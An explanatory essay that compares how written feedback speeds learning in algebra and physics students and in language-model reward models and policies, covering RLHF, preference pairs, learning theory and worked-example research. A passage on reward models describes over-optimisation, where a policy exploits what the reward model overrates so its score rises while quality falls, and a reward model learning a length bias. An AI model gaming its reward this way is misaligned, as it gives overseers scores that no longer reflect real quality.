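# Why written feedback speeds learning in students and in reward models

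## Students, reward models and the kinds of help they receive

Feedback is information about an attempt that a learner can use to do better on the next one. It can be a tick or a cross, or a page of comments. Educational psychologists have long studied whether the longer kinds are worth a teacher's time. More recently, AI researchers have faced a similar question while training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much of that training depends on people who judge a program's answers, and good judges are scarce and expensive. Researchers in both fields have found that learners can improve more with the same amount of practice, or as much with less, when an explanation comes with the answer or the mark. The reason is less settled, partly because the two fields measure learning differently and partly because "explanation" covers several kinds of help.

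### One student, one equation

A student in an introductory algebra class has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. She multiplies the x by 3 but forgets to multiply the 2, so she writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3 instead of 6. If her teacher puts a cross beside the answer, she knows it is wrong but has to find the mistake herself. She may check the arithmetic, which is fine, and never look at the bracket. If the teacher writes "the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, so the first line should be 3x − 6 = 12", she knows which line to change and has a rule for the next equation.

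The cross is a verdict, which is feedback only on whether, or how far, an attempt was right. Marks and scores are also verdicts. The teacher's sentence is a critique, which is written feedback on what is good or wrong in an attempt and why.

Help can also come before the attempt. Suppose the student had first studied a solved equation: 2(x + 5) = 16, so 2x + 10 = 16, so 2x = 6, so x = 3. This is a worked example, a problem with a step-by-step solution. *Teaching Strategies for Improving Algebra Knowledge in Middle and High School Students*, a guide from What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, lists solved problems first among its three recommendations. The examples can contain mistakes, although What Works Clearinghouse expects some teachers to worry that these will confuse the class.

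While reading the example, the student might stop at the second line and ask herself where the 10 came from. She might reason that two copies of x + 5 contain two fives, so the 2 has to multiply both terms. This reasoning is a self-explanation, which is any explanation that learners produce for themselves while studying or solving problems, whether or not someone prompted them.

### One reward model, two answers

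A computer can check that x = 6, but it can't check in the same way whether a short story is good or a reply is tactful, and people cannot read everything that a language model writes during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained small models directly on scores from an expert (a stronger language model standing in for a person) to see how good they could get, and this took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. Developers therefore collect a smaller number of judgements and use them to train a reward model to score outputs as a human or expert judge would. They then use its scores to train the policy, the model that writes the answers.

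*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described what became the standard method. Hired labellers first wrote model answers, which the language model learned to imitate. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the reward model learned from those rankings. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels and learned from the reward model's scores.

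The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the judge prefers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source because political positions change. The user preferred the second answer.

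To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in a small one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The number is the score r of an answer to a given prompt. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

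P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering the ranking loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the untrained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the judge's actual choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. After some training, the scores might be 1.0 and −0.5. The difference is then 1.5, the probability 0.82 and the loss 0.20. Training pushes the difference up with a strength of one minus the probability, so the push weakens from 0.62 to 0.18 as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change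 it, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

This calculation doesn't take into account why the judge chose as she did. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but also longer and more cautious, and the model can lower its loss by rewarding any of these features. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes the result as a single number that has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries, then tested them on summaries that people had improved by shortening. Human judges picked the improved version 76.4% of the time, but one of the larger reward models did so only 62.6% of the time because it had acquired a bias towards length.

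In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), Zihuiwen Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues had a language model write a short critique of each answer in a pair and attached it to the end of that answer. The reward model then scored the answer and critique together. The labels were the same with or without critiques, and recorded which answer the judge preferred and, on a three-point scale, how much better it was. The ranking loss was also the same, and required a wider gap between the scores when the preference was stronger. Only the input changed, which could now include a statement that one answer names the wrong president, for example.

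### From scores to a better policy

Once the reward model can rank answers, the policy writes new ones, and their scores determine which become more likely. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a simple version of this rule. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the reward model computes the probability that the first would beat the second, and the training signal is that probability minus one half. With the earlier scores of 1.0 and −0.5, the signal is +0.32 for the better answer and −0.32 for the worse. The update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

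Left alone, a policy will drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty for moving away from its starting version, which Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the score:

reward = r − β log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, and a score of 1.0 counts as 0.77. The penalty slows the drift but does not stop it. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its quality by the true judge falls. Ye and Benton's method accounts for this by training until the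 expert's scores stop improving, collecting fresh written feedback on what the policy now produces, updating the reward model and then resuming training.

The machine case has two learners, the policy and the reward model. The algebra student is more like the policy because she solves equations, while a reward model only marks them. The reward model's training is closer to that of an apprentice examiner. Some researchers give written feedback to the policy as well. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way needed less than half as many samples as it did with scores alone. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with a formal version of the problem, in which the learner observes text in place of a hidden reward.

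### Worked examples, self-explanations and critiques

The claim that "explanation helps learning" conflates critiques, worked examples and self-explanations, which differ in who writes them and when. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, defines formative feedback as information communicated to learners to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve their learning, and adds that it usually responds to something the learner has done. A critique fits that definition, but a worked example given before any attempt does not, because there is nothing yet to respond to, and neither does a self-explanation, because it comes from the learner. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, also distinguishes explanations that learners generate from those that a teacher or textbook provides.

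Worked examples and feedback overlap. Shute lists worked examples among the types of feedback, and a teacher who hands back a full solution after a failed attempt is certainly giving feedback. *Focus on Formative Feedback* also separates verification, the simple judgement of right or wrong, from elaboration, which can discuss the particular error, offer a hint or supply a worked example. Here, "verdict" means verification, and "critique" means elaboration that addresses the learner's own attempt.

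| Kind of help | Who writes it | When it comes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Teacher, labeller or expert | After an attempt | Right or wrong, a score, or which of two answers is better |
| Critique | Teacher, expert or another model | After an attempt | What is good or wrong in the attempt, and why |
| Self-explanation | The learner | During study or solving | The learner's own reason for a step or an idea |
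| Worked example | Teacher or textbook | Usually before an attempt | A full solution, step by step |

Model training has rough counterparts to all four. A preference label is a verdict. The answers that InstructGPT's labellers wrote for it to imitate served partly as worked examples, although a finished answer may not show the steps behind it. A reward model that writes out its reasons before giving a score does something like self-explanation.

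Evidence about one kind of help does not necessarily apply to another, and combining two kinds can make them less effective. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) found that worked examples helped less when they were paired with prompts to self-explain.

### What "faster" means

In studies of students, "faster" usually means a higher test score after the same lesson. Researchers teach two groups in different ways, test both, and report an effect size, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

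d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The variant g adds a correction for small samples. Barbieri and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.48 for worked examples in mathematics. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, that would be a lead of about 7 marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average student in the worked-example group would outscore roughly 68% of the comparison group.

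Students given the same lesson may spend different amounts of time on it. Bisra, whose meta-analysis found a similar average effect for prompts to self-explain, describes a 1994 experiment in which Chi and colleagues had eighth-graders study a text on blood circulation. One group explained each line to themselves and the other read each line twice. The explainers learned more, but they also spent almost twice as long on the text, about an extra hour. Bisra notes that most studies of self-explanation do not report how long each group took, so some of what looks like faster learning may come from extra study time.

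For a reward model, researchers more often fix the level of performance and count the attempts, labels or judgements needed to reach it. The fewer a learner needs, the greater its sample efficiency. The level is typically accuracy, the share of fresh preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. A perfect score is unattainable where the judges disagree, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ye and colleagues make a claim about sample efficiency when they report that 5,000 pairs with good critiques did as well as about 90,000 without. Ye and Benton also count expert judgements, but they measure how much the policy improves.

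These multiples sound enormous beside half a standard deviation, partly because accuracy grows slowly with data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling added about 1.1% to accuracy. Using eight times as many comparisons, which is three doublings, therefore adds a little over 3%. Any other change that added the same 3%, such as adding written reasons, would count as an eightfold saving in labels.

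Large savings in feedback are also possible without written comments. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method trained on 200,000. Each was only a choice between two answers, simulated by a large reward model. The savings came mainly from updating the policy as the choices arrived and from asking about pairs where the reward model being trained was uncertain. A fair test of critiques has to keep factors like these the same with and without critiques.

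Researchers can't convert an effect size into a saving in labels, or the reverse, unless they know how performance changes with practice under each method. On a graph of performance against practice, an effect size is the vertical gap between the two methods' curves at one amount of practice, and a saving in labels is the horizontal gap at one level of performance. An experiment with two groups and one final test gives only one point on each curve. The horizontal gap also changes along the curves. Asghari and colleagues expect their tenfold saving to become a thousandfold one at a million choices.

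Gains in students and reward models are also hard to compare because they are measured in different units. An effect size divides a gain by the spread of scores among students, and a reward model has no comparable group. Ye and Benton ran each of their methods only once or twice. With more runs, the gain could be divided by the variation between them, but the runs would be near-copies of one program and differ little, so the result could look huge next to a classroom effect. Counting labels also leaves out time. An expert who writes a page of reasons spends longer than one who clicks on the better answer. In both papers on critiques, a language model did the writing, so their savings are in judgements, not hours of human work.

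### Three explanations and three conditions

One explanation for the gains is that words carry more information than a mark, so a learner can correct more after each attempt. Another is that explained steps save a novice from having to search for a solution, which takes effort but doesn't teach the method. The third is that learners benefit from the act of explaining, so they should gain most from what they work out and put into words themselves.

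How much a learner gains should also depend on the quality of the help, since a critique can be vague or wrong. Prior knowledge also matters, because a student who can already expand brackets may gain nothing from being shown how, or may even do worse. Timing could matter for both kinds of learner, because a comment may arrive after a student has forgotten what she was thinking, or after a policy has stopped writing the sort of answer the expert criticised.

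## The view that words carry more information than a mark

The information explanation is the simplest of the three. A learner begins with many possible answers, or many possible rules for reaching them, and each piece of feedback eliminates some. A written comment should speed learning because it can eliminate more of them than a mark can.

In the algebra example, the cross rules out one value of x, while the teacher's sentence about the bracket also rules out an arithmetic slip or a misread sign as the cause of the mistake. The label on the two answers about South Africa's president leaves open whether the judge cared about accuracy, length or caution. More labels will eventually show which one mattered, but only once the data include pairs in which the correct answer is shorter or blunter. A critique pointing out that one answer names the wrong president can show this on the first pair.

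Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A tick or a cross carries at most one bit, and so does a preference label, because each has only two possible values. A score with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits. Many verdicts carry much less than their maximum, since a cross that everyone expected adds almost no information. There are far more possible sentences than marks or scores, so a sentence can carry many more bits.

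### Hypotheses, a verifier and a measure of difficulty

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turned this intuition into a theory. Their learner makes an attempt and receives a comment on it. The attempt also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses by not making the best possible attempt every time.

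The learner works with hypotheses, which are descriptions, in words or code, complete enough to determine the reward for every attempt and the feedback each would receive. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe the user's tastes. A verifier then checks each hypothesis against the feedback and returns 0 if the two are consistent, or a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code, because a hypothesis that passes may still be false.

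One example uses a coin whose probability of landing heads may be 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and hears "match". The verifier penalises the hypothesis of 0, since a coin that never lands heads could not have matched, and passes the other two. This feedback carries no more information than the reward would. If the learner had heard that she missed and that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier could have counted this against 0.5.

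To measure how much a kind of feedback helps, Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension. Imagine a learner who makes attempts in the least helpful order possible. An attempt counts if two hypotheses still fit all the earlier feedback and yet predict different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest run in which every attempt counts. In symbols, an attempt a does not count after attempts a₁ to aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

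Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the verifier's penalty, o is the feedback that would arrive if η′ were true, ℓ_min is the smallest expected penalty under any hypothesis on that feedback, r is the predicted reward, and ε is a difference small enough to ignore. The sum measures how badly η fits feedback produced by η′. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few attempts is enough to determine the rewards of all the others.

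### Five steps with ten possible statements each

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a reasoning problem with one correct solution, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solution has five steps and the learner chooses each from the same ten statements, so there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible solutions. Suppose also that her first attempt goes wrong at step 3.

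| What the learner hears | Solutions still possible | Difficulty with S statements and L steps | Difficulty with S = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is wrong | 99,999 | S^L | 100,000 |
| Step 3 is the first mistake | 900 | S × L | 50 |
| Step 3 is the first mistake, and here is the right step 3 | 100 | L | 5 |
| Here is the whole solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A mark alone rules out only the solution the learner has just tried. Which attempt will earn the reward still depends on which of the untried solutions is correct, so every attempt counts, and the longest run of attempts is as long as the list of solutions.

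Once she knows that step 3 is the first mistake, she also knows that steps 1 and 2 are right. Nine statements remain for step 3 and ten for each of the last two steps, which leaves 900 possible solutions. She also knows that any solution with the same statement at step 3 will fail, so even in the longest run of attempts, no statement can be the first mistake twice at the same step. She can therefore fail at most ten times at each of the five steps, or 50 times in total, and the full proof adds one attempt for the correct solution.

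Each correction supplies at least one new step, so five corrections are enough. The whole solution supplies every step at once. The four kinds of feedback on this attempt carry about 0.00001, 6.8, 10 and 16.6 bits.

The figures in the last column are orders of growth, not counts of trials. They show how difficulty rises as problems get longer or offer more choices. With ten steps instead of five, they would be 10 billion, 100, 10 and 1. A learner who guesses at random among the remaining possibilities would need, on average, about 50,000 attempts to reach the solution with verdicts, 23 or 24 if she is told where the first mistake is, and 5 or 6 with corrections. With the whole solution she would need two, counting the failed attempt that prompted it.

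The example treats all 100,000 solutions as equally plausible at the start. A student or a trained language model will dismiss most of them as absurd, so either will need far fewer guesses even with a bare mark. The example also concerns a single problem that the learner can attempt repeatedly. A learner who is shown the whole solution needs only 1 attempt because she can copy it out, which may not help her with the next equation.

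None of the four kinds of feedback contains a reason. A teacher could convey "Step 3" by underlining that line. On the information view, a set of marks for each step should work as well as a paragraph that narrows the possibilities by the same amount.

### What the proofs assume and what they establish

The theory rests on three assumptions. First, the learner has a working verifier, which lets her interpret the feedback. Second, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one. Third, the true hypothesis is among those she considers, and she knows what reward each of them implies. A student who thinks brackets are only punctuation does not meet the third assumption, because she has no hypothesis that her teacher's comment could confirm.

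Xu and colleagues can relax these conditions a little. Occasional misreadings do no harm if they average out. If the verifier is off by an average of Δ, the bound on regret grows by a term of order √Δ per attempt, and an error of up to δ in the learner's predicted rewards adds 2δ per attempt. With either error, the theory no longer guarantees that a learner will close in on the best attempt, however many comments she receives.

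Their main comparison with rewards concerns feedback that discriminates between them. If two hypotheses predict different rewards for an attempt, the verifier must be able to tell them apart from the feedback on it:

(difference in predicted reward)² ≤ C × (expected extra penalty for the false hypothesis)

where C is a constant. Xu and colleagues prove that such feedback is no harder to learn from than the reward itself. The proof takes the longest run of attempts that count under written feedback. Before each one, two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but disagree about the coming reward. Because the comments discriminate, two hypotheses that fit the same comments must also have nearly agreed on the earlier rewards. A learner who saw only the rewards would have been just as unsure at every point, so her longest run is at least as long.

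The comment "Watch your brackets" fails the condition if the student can't tell from it whether her answer was right. According to Xu and colleagues, a preference between two answers also fails, because it does not determine the reward for either one. The theorem therefore compares written feedback with scores and does not cover a critique that replaces a preference label. If the critique accompanies the label, as in the reward-model experiments, a simpler argument applies, which is that the learner still has the label and could in principle ignore the critique.

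A small dimension guarantees that learning can be fast, but learning can also be fast when the dimension is large. In Xu and colleagues' counterexample, the feedback names the best attempt, and the rewards for all the others are arbitrary. The dimension is infinite because the learner never finds out those other rewards, but she only has to follow the advice. Their algorithm, HELiX, solves the problem in one step. It keeps every hypothesis that roughly fits the feedback and stops exploring once a single attempt is best under all of them.

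The measure is therefore not a lower bound on difficulty, and comparing two dimensions only compares two guarantees. The 100,000 for bare verdicts does reflect a real difficulty, but for a separate reason. Finding one solution among 100,000 equally likely ones by trial and error takes at least about 50,000 guesses on average.

### Reasons that are available only during training

A student taking an exam has to solve new equations without her teacher's comments. Vapnik and Vashist described a similar situation for machines in 2009 and called it learning using privileged information. An ordinary training example pairs an input x with the right answer y. In this setting, each example also has a third item, x*, which Lopez-Paz and Vapnik (2015) describe in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* as holding a teacher's explanation of the example. The explanations are missing at test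 time, so the learner has to use them during training to build a rule that works from x alone.

Written explanations may reduce the number of examples a learner needs by making its error shrink faster. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the slow rate as 1/√n for n examples. Ignoring constant factors, a learner at that rate needs 10,000 examples to bring its error down to 1%, while a learner at a rate of 1/n needs 100. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) credits Vapnik and Vashist with proving that privileged information can speed up learning when the class of functions the learner applies to it is low-dimensional, which roughly means that the functions have few adjustable parts. The explanations therefore have to be simpler to learn from than the original problem, which may not be the case if a student must first decode her teacher's notation.

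*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) sets out similar conditions. The teacher's function has to come from a small class of functions and be closer to the truth than the learner could get alone. The learner also has to be able to match the teacher at a faster rate than the slow rate, because otherwise a better teacher makes no difference.

This theory fits the exam better than it fits some reward models. Ye and colleagues had their reward model score each answer together with its critique, so the model received the explanation as input and didn't have to learn to score answers without it.

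### How many examples written steps can save

Since 2025, theorists have studied a version of the problem designed for language models. In a framework that Joshi and colleagues introduced, a program writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by applying the same rule to everything written so far. The last token is the answer. One learner sees questions and their answers, and another also sees all the steps in between. Both must then answer new questions.

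Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare the second learner to someone who studies mathematics by watching a master's false starts as well as reading the finished proofs. They show that the number of examples this learner needs does not grow with the number of steps, T. For the learner who sees only answers, that number can grow at almost any rate between no growth and growth in proportion to T. The benefit of written steps therefore ranges from small to very large, depending on the task.

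The scale also depends on the VC dimension, d, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For binary tokens, and leaving out constant factors, the numbers of examples are:

with steps: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

with answers only, at worst: (dT + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the maximum error rate allowed and δ is the chance that the trained learner exceeds it. If d is 10 and both ε and δ are 0.05, the first formula gives about 260 examples for a chain of any length, while the second gives about 20,000 for a chain of 100 steps.

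Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the first figure by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and letting them vote on each token. Any one predictor may well make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but at any given step most of them are usually right. However, each example in this comparison contains a full chain of correct steps, which somebody has to write. Counting examples ignores that work and so favours written steps, just as counting judgements favours critiques.

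A separate measure puts a value on each explained example. Consider a pupil who compares 8.25 with 8.31 by reading 25 and 31 as whole numbers. She gets the right answer, and will go on getting right answers until she meets 8.9 and 8.10. The final answer to the first question can't distinguish her rule from the correct one, but written steps that compare tenths with tenths can. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, express this as

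I = −log P(both rules give the same steps and the same answer)

for the wrong rule that is hardest to tell from the right one, among those that give wrong answers more than a share ε of the time. The number of examples needed is then proportional to 1/I instead of 1/ε. If the wrong rule gives a wrong answer on just over 1% of questions but matches the right one in both steps and answer on only half of them, I is 0.69. One explained example is then worth about 69 with answers only.

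Steps unrelated to the answer add nothing, but if one set of steps reveals the entire rule, a single example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that steps never increase the number of examples needed, provided that the learner can represent the true rule, including its steps. Otherwise, steps can do harm. In one of their cases, the learner could fit every answer but none of the teacher's steps. Training it to reproduce both gives no guarantee, and it would do better to ignore the steps.

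Language models also choose their tokens partly at random, so a written chain gives only one noisy draw from the probabilities at each step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that seeing the steps can still greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but only up to a limit. A learner that sees only answers needs at most roughly M/ε times as many examples as one that sees the steps, where M is the number of steps and the learner with steps meets a somewhat stricter standard of accuracy. In one simple class of models, each token depends on the previous d tokens. For chains of d² tokens, learning takes about d/ε examples with steps and d²/ε without, so when d is 100, the steps reduce the number of examples roughly a hundredfold.

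Doron-Arad and colleagues also find a difference that information alone can't explain. For the same class of models, a computer can learn from written steps in a feasible amount of time. It can't do so from answers alone, under the standard assumption that a certain noisy code-breaking problem is hard. A modest number of answers contains enough information, so the remaining obstacle is the search, which the second explanation covers.

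### When a single score is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this view. They studied policies that learn from past attempts and compared a reward for every step with one total for the whole attempt. With good enough data, learning from the total is statistically no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Their method finds scores for individual steps that add up to the observed totals, much as a shopper could work out each item's price from enough receipts that list the items but show only the total. The result extends to preference pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

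Those extra factors can be large. In the main bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data required by eight. The data must also cover the steps that a better policy would take, and the amount needed rises in proportion to how rare those steps are. In the five-step problem, random attempts produce the full correct solution once in 100,000 tries. If each step is judged together with everything before it, coverage is as poor as it can be, and the two theories no longer conflict. Totals are enough when the learner already produces good steps fairly often.

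*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on identical sets of mathematical solutions, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. In practice, labels for each step produced clearly better reward models than labels for the outcome at every amount of data. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap reflects weaknesses in the training methods, not a lack of information in the outcome.

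*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, predicts that training a model to check solutions of n steps takes n/ln n times as many examples when only the outcome is labelled as when each step is labelled. For 20 steps the predicted ratio is 6.7, and the ratio measured on a set of mathematics problems was 4.8. The prediction holds only if the steps are not redundant. Where nobody can verify this, the thesis treats the two kinds of label as equally efficient.

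Both experiments support the idea that finer feedback teaches more. But a label on each step only marks it right or wrong, and twenty such labels can carry up to 20 bits without any written explanation.

### Information offered and information used

Most of these results concern what a learner could extract from feedback, which may be more than the learner uses. A student may look at her mark and skip the comment, or read it and not understand the word "distribute". A reward model may receive a critique and keep favouring longer answers. A longer comment may also offer no more information than a short one. Under the measure Xu and colleagues propose, random text has an infinite dimension whatever its length.

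A defender of the view can reply that the theory already excludes learners who can't use a comment, so they don't contradict its theorems. Its first assumption is that the learner can interpret the feedback, and the work on privileged information requires a student who can match the teacher.

The reply is correct, but it makes the view harder to test. If every failure to learn from a comment counts as a failure of interpretation, the view predicts nothing about any particular learner. Researchers need to check interpretation separately, for example by asking a student which line a comment refers to before she tries again. Xu and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model playing Battleship, where the player locates hidden ships on a grid. They reviewed ten games by hand and found that the model's candidate hypotheses included the true one at about 96% of steps.

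Xu and colleagues' main experiments show how much can depend on the way a learner uses feedback. An agent built on an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played Battleship and Minesweeper by forming one hypothesis and acting on it. HELiX used the same model to propose several hypotheses, score possible moves under each and choose between them. It earned more reward in both games from the same kind of feedback, but it also used about four times as many tokens, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. Xu and colleagues did not vary how informative the feedback was, so these experiments can't show whether richer comments help.

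## The view that explained steps spare the learner a costly search

A learner may have enough information to identify the right method and still not find it. According to the second explanation, worked examples and critiques speed learning because they shorten the search. Educational psychologists developed this idea in the 1980s to explain why students can solve many problems and learn little from them. AI researchers now face a search problem too, because a policy that learns from its successes cannot start learning until it succeeds.

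### Working backwards from the goal

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at a given moment and has room for only a few new items. Experts get around this limit with schemas, patterns in long-term memory that let them recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it. A beginner sees 3(x − 2) = 12 as a string of separate symbols, while an experienced student sees it as one item, a bracket to expand.

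Suppose a beginner has to solve (x + b)/c = d for x. She knows the last line should have x alone on one side, so she works backwards from there. She thinks of subtracting b, but b is inside a fraction, so she sets herself the smaller goal of getting rid of c and looks for a move that will do it. Meanwhile she has to remember the equation, the main goal, the smaller goal and the moves she has already rejected. Psychologists call this strategy means-ends analysis, and it often produces the right answer. But according to the theory, the strategy leaves her too little memory to notice the pattern, which is to undo the outermost operation first.

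A worked example would show the learner (x + b)/c = d, then x + b = cd, then x = cd − b. She only has to compare neighbouring lines to see what changed. Cognitive load theory counts the effort of searching as extraneous load, which comes from the way a lesson presents its material. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material itself, and many versions of the theory add germane load, the effort that goes into building a schema. A worked example should reduce the extraneous load and leave more capacity for building the schema.

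### Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments

Teaching with worked examples went against the usual advice. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) recall in *Learning from Examples* that many prominent educators favoured practice, and that studies of chess experts seemed to support them. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper tested worked examples in five algebra experiments. Some students solved a series of problems, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem. Both groups studied for the same amount of time. On a later test, the students who had studied examples solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper (*Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples*).

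The advantage did not extend to problems that differed even modestly from the ones in the lesson. For example, a student who has learned to multiply by c and then subtract b may apply the same steps to x/c + b = d and write x = cd − b instead of x = c(d − b). This is difficult to explain under the theory, because a student with enough spare memory to learn the pattern should be able to handle a small change to it. The students may instead have learned a procedure that works only for one layout of equation.

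Records of how students worked give more direct evidence about search. Atkinson and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which students who had only practice exercises tended to use trial and error. Those who saw worked examples first often used more efficient methods and seemed to pay more attention to the structure of the problem. The examples evidently reduced searching, but it is harder to tell whether this helped the students learn more, or whether they searched less because they had already picked up a good method from the example.

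Researchers have since repeated the comparison many times. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, which found the average effect of g = 0.48, started from 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles. These reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes, with students from elementary school to university. One study often supplied several effect sizes, so the analysis used a method that doesn't treat them as independent. The effect was medium-sized both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it, although a theory about search might predict a larger effect at the start, when students have the most searching to do.

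Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than those that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. Cognitive load theory can explain this, because a student who reads a wrong solution has to find the mistake and work out the right step, and so does some of the searching that a correct example would have spared her. Examples with prompts to self-explain produced smaller gains than examples without them, but this does not mean that students with prompts did worse than students who only solved problems. These comparisons are also between studies, which may have differed in topic, age group or test.

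### A stronger comparison in a physics course

Unaided problem solving is a weak comparison for worked examples, since few teachers leave beginners entirely alone. In November 2026, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues reported a harder test in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*. Their 86 students were learning to apply Gauss's law, which relates the electric field through a closed surface to the charge inside it. The researchers randomly assigned nine class groups to one of three kinds of material: a worked example in a PDF, with questions that prompted students to explain the steps; the same example delivered by a chatbot, which could discuss their answers and explain further; or the ordinary lecture notes. All the students had already heard a lecture on the law, and all worked on the same problem.

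| Material | Score before | Score after | Four weeks later (57 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with chatbot | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Worked example in a PDF | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| Lecture notes | 59% | 67% | 65% |

All three groups improved, and the differences between their gains were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The PDF group gained slightly less than the group with lecture notes. Four weeks later it was well ahead of that group (d = 1.22), but only 57 students took all three tests, and among them part of the lead existed before the lesson. The study therefore doesn't show that worked examples beat good notes. It was also so small that a simple comparison of two groups of 29 students would detect a true advantage of 0.48, the average in the meta-analysis, less than half the time. The chatbot ran on a small open model from 2025, so a stronger one might have helped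 more.

Students could choose their own help for a later homework problem. In each of the three groups, between 62% and 71% used only the PDF and at most 8% used only the chatbot. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the PDF let students finish the assignment faster, whereas the chatbot kept asking questions. If they are right, a worked example can also spare students effort that they would have learned from.

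### One success in a thousand attempts

In machine learning, the argument concerns a policy that is told whether each attempt is right but rarely succeeds. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts such a policy needs. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest training method takes the adjustment that would make the policy more likely to write an attempt again and multiplies it by that attempt's reward, so wrong attempts contribute nothing to training. The policy needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success, and about 37% of batches of 1,000 will contain none.

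A single success is also an unreliable guide, because the adjustment reinforces everything in the solution, including choices that had nothing to do with its being correct. Song and colleagues therefore compare the signal in the updates with the noise. Let p be the success rate, and consider one direction in which the policy could change. Among successful attempts, let m be the average of g in that direction, which we can take as positive, and let s be its root mean square, the square root of the average of g². Only a share p of attempts succeed, so:

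average contribution of an attempt = p × m

root mean square contribution = √p × s

signal-to-noise ratio = √p × (m / s) ≤ √p

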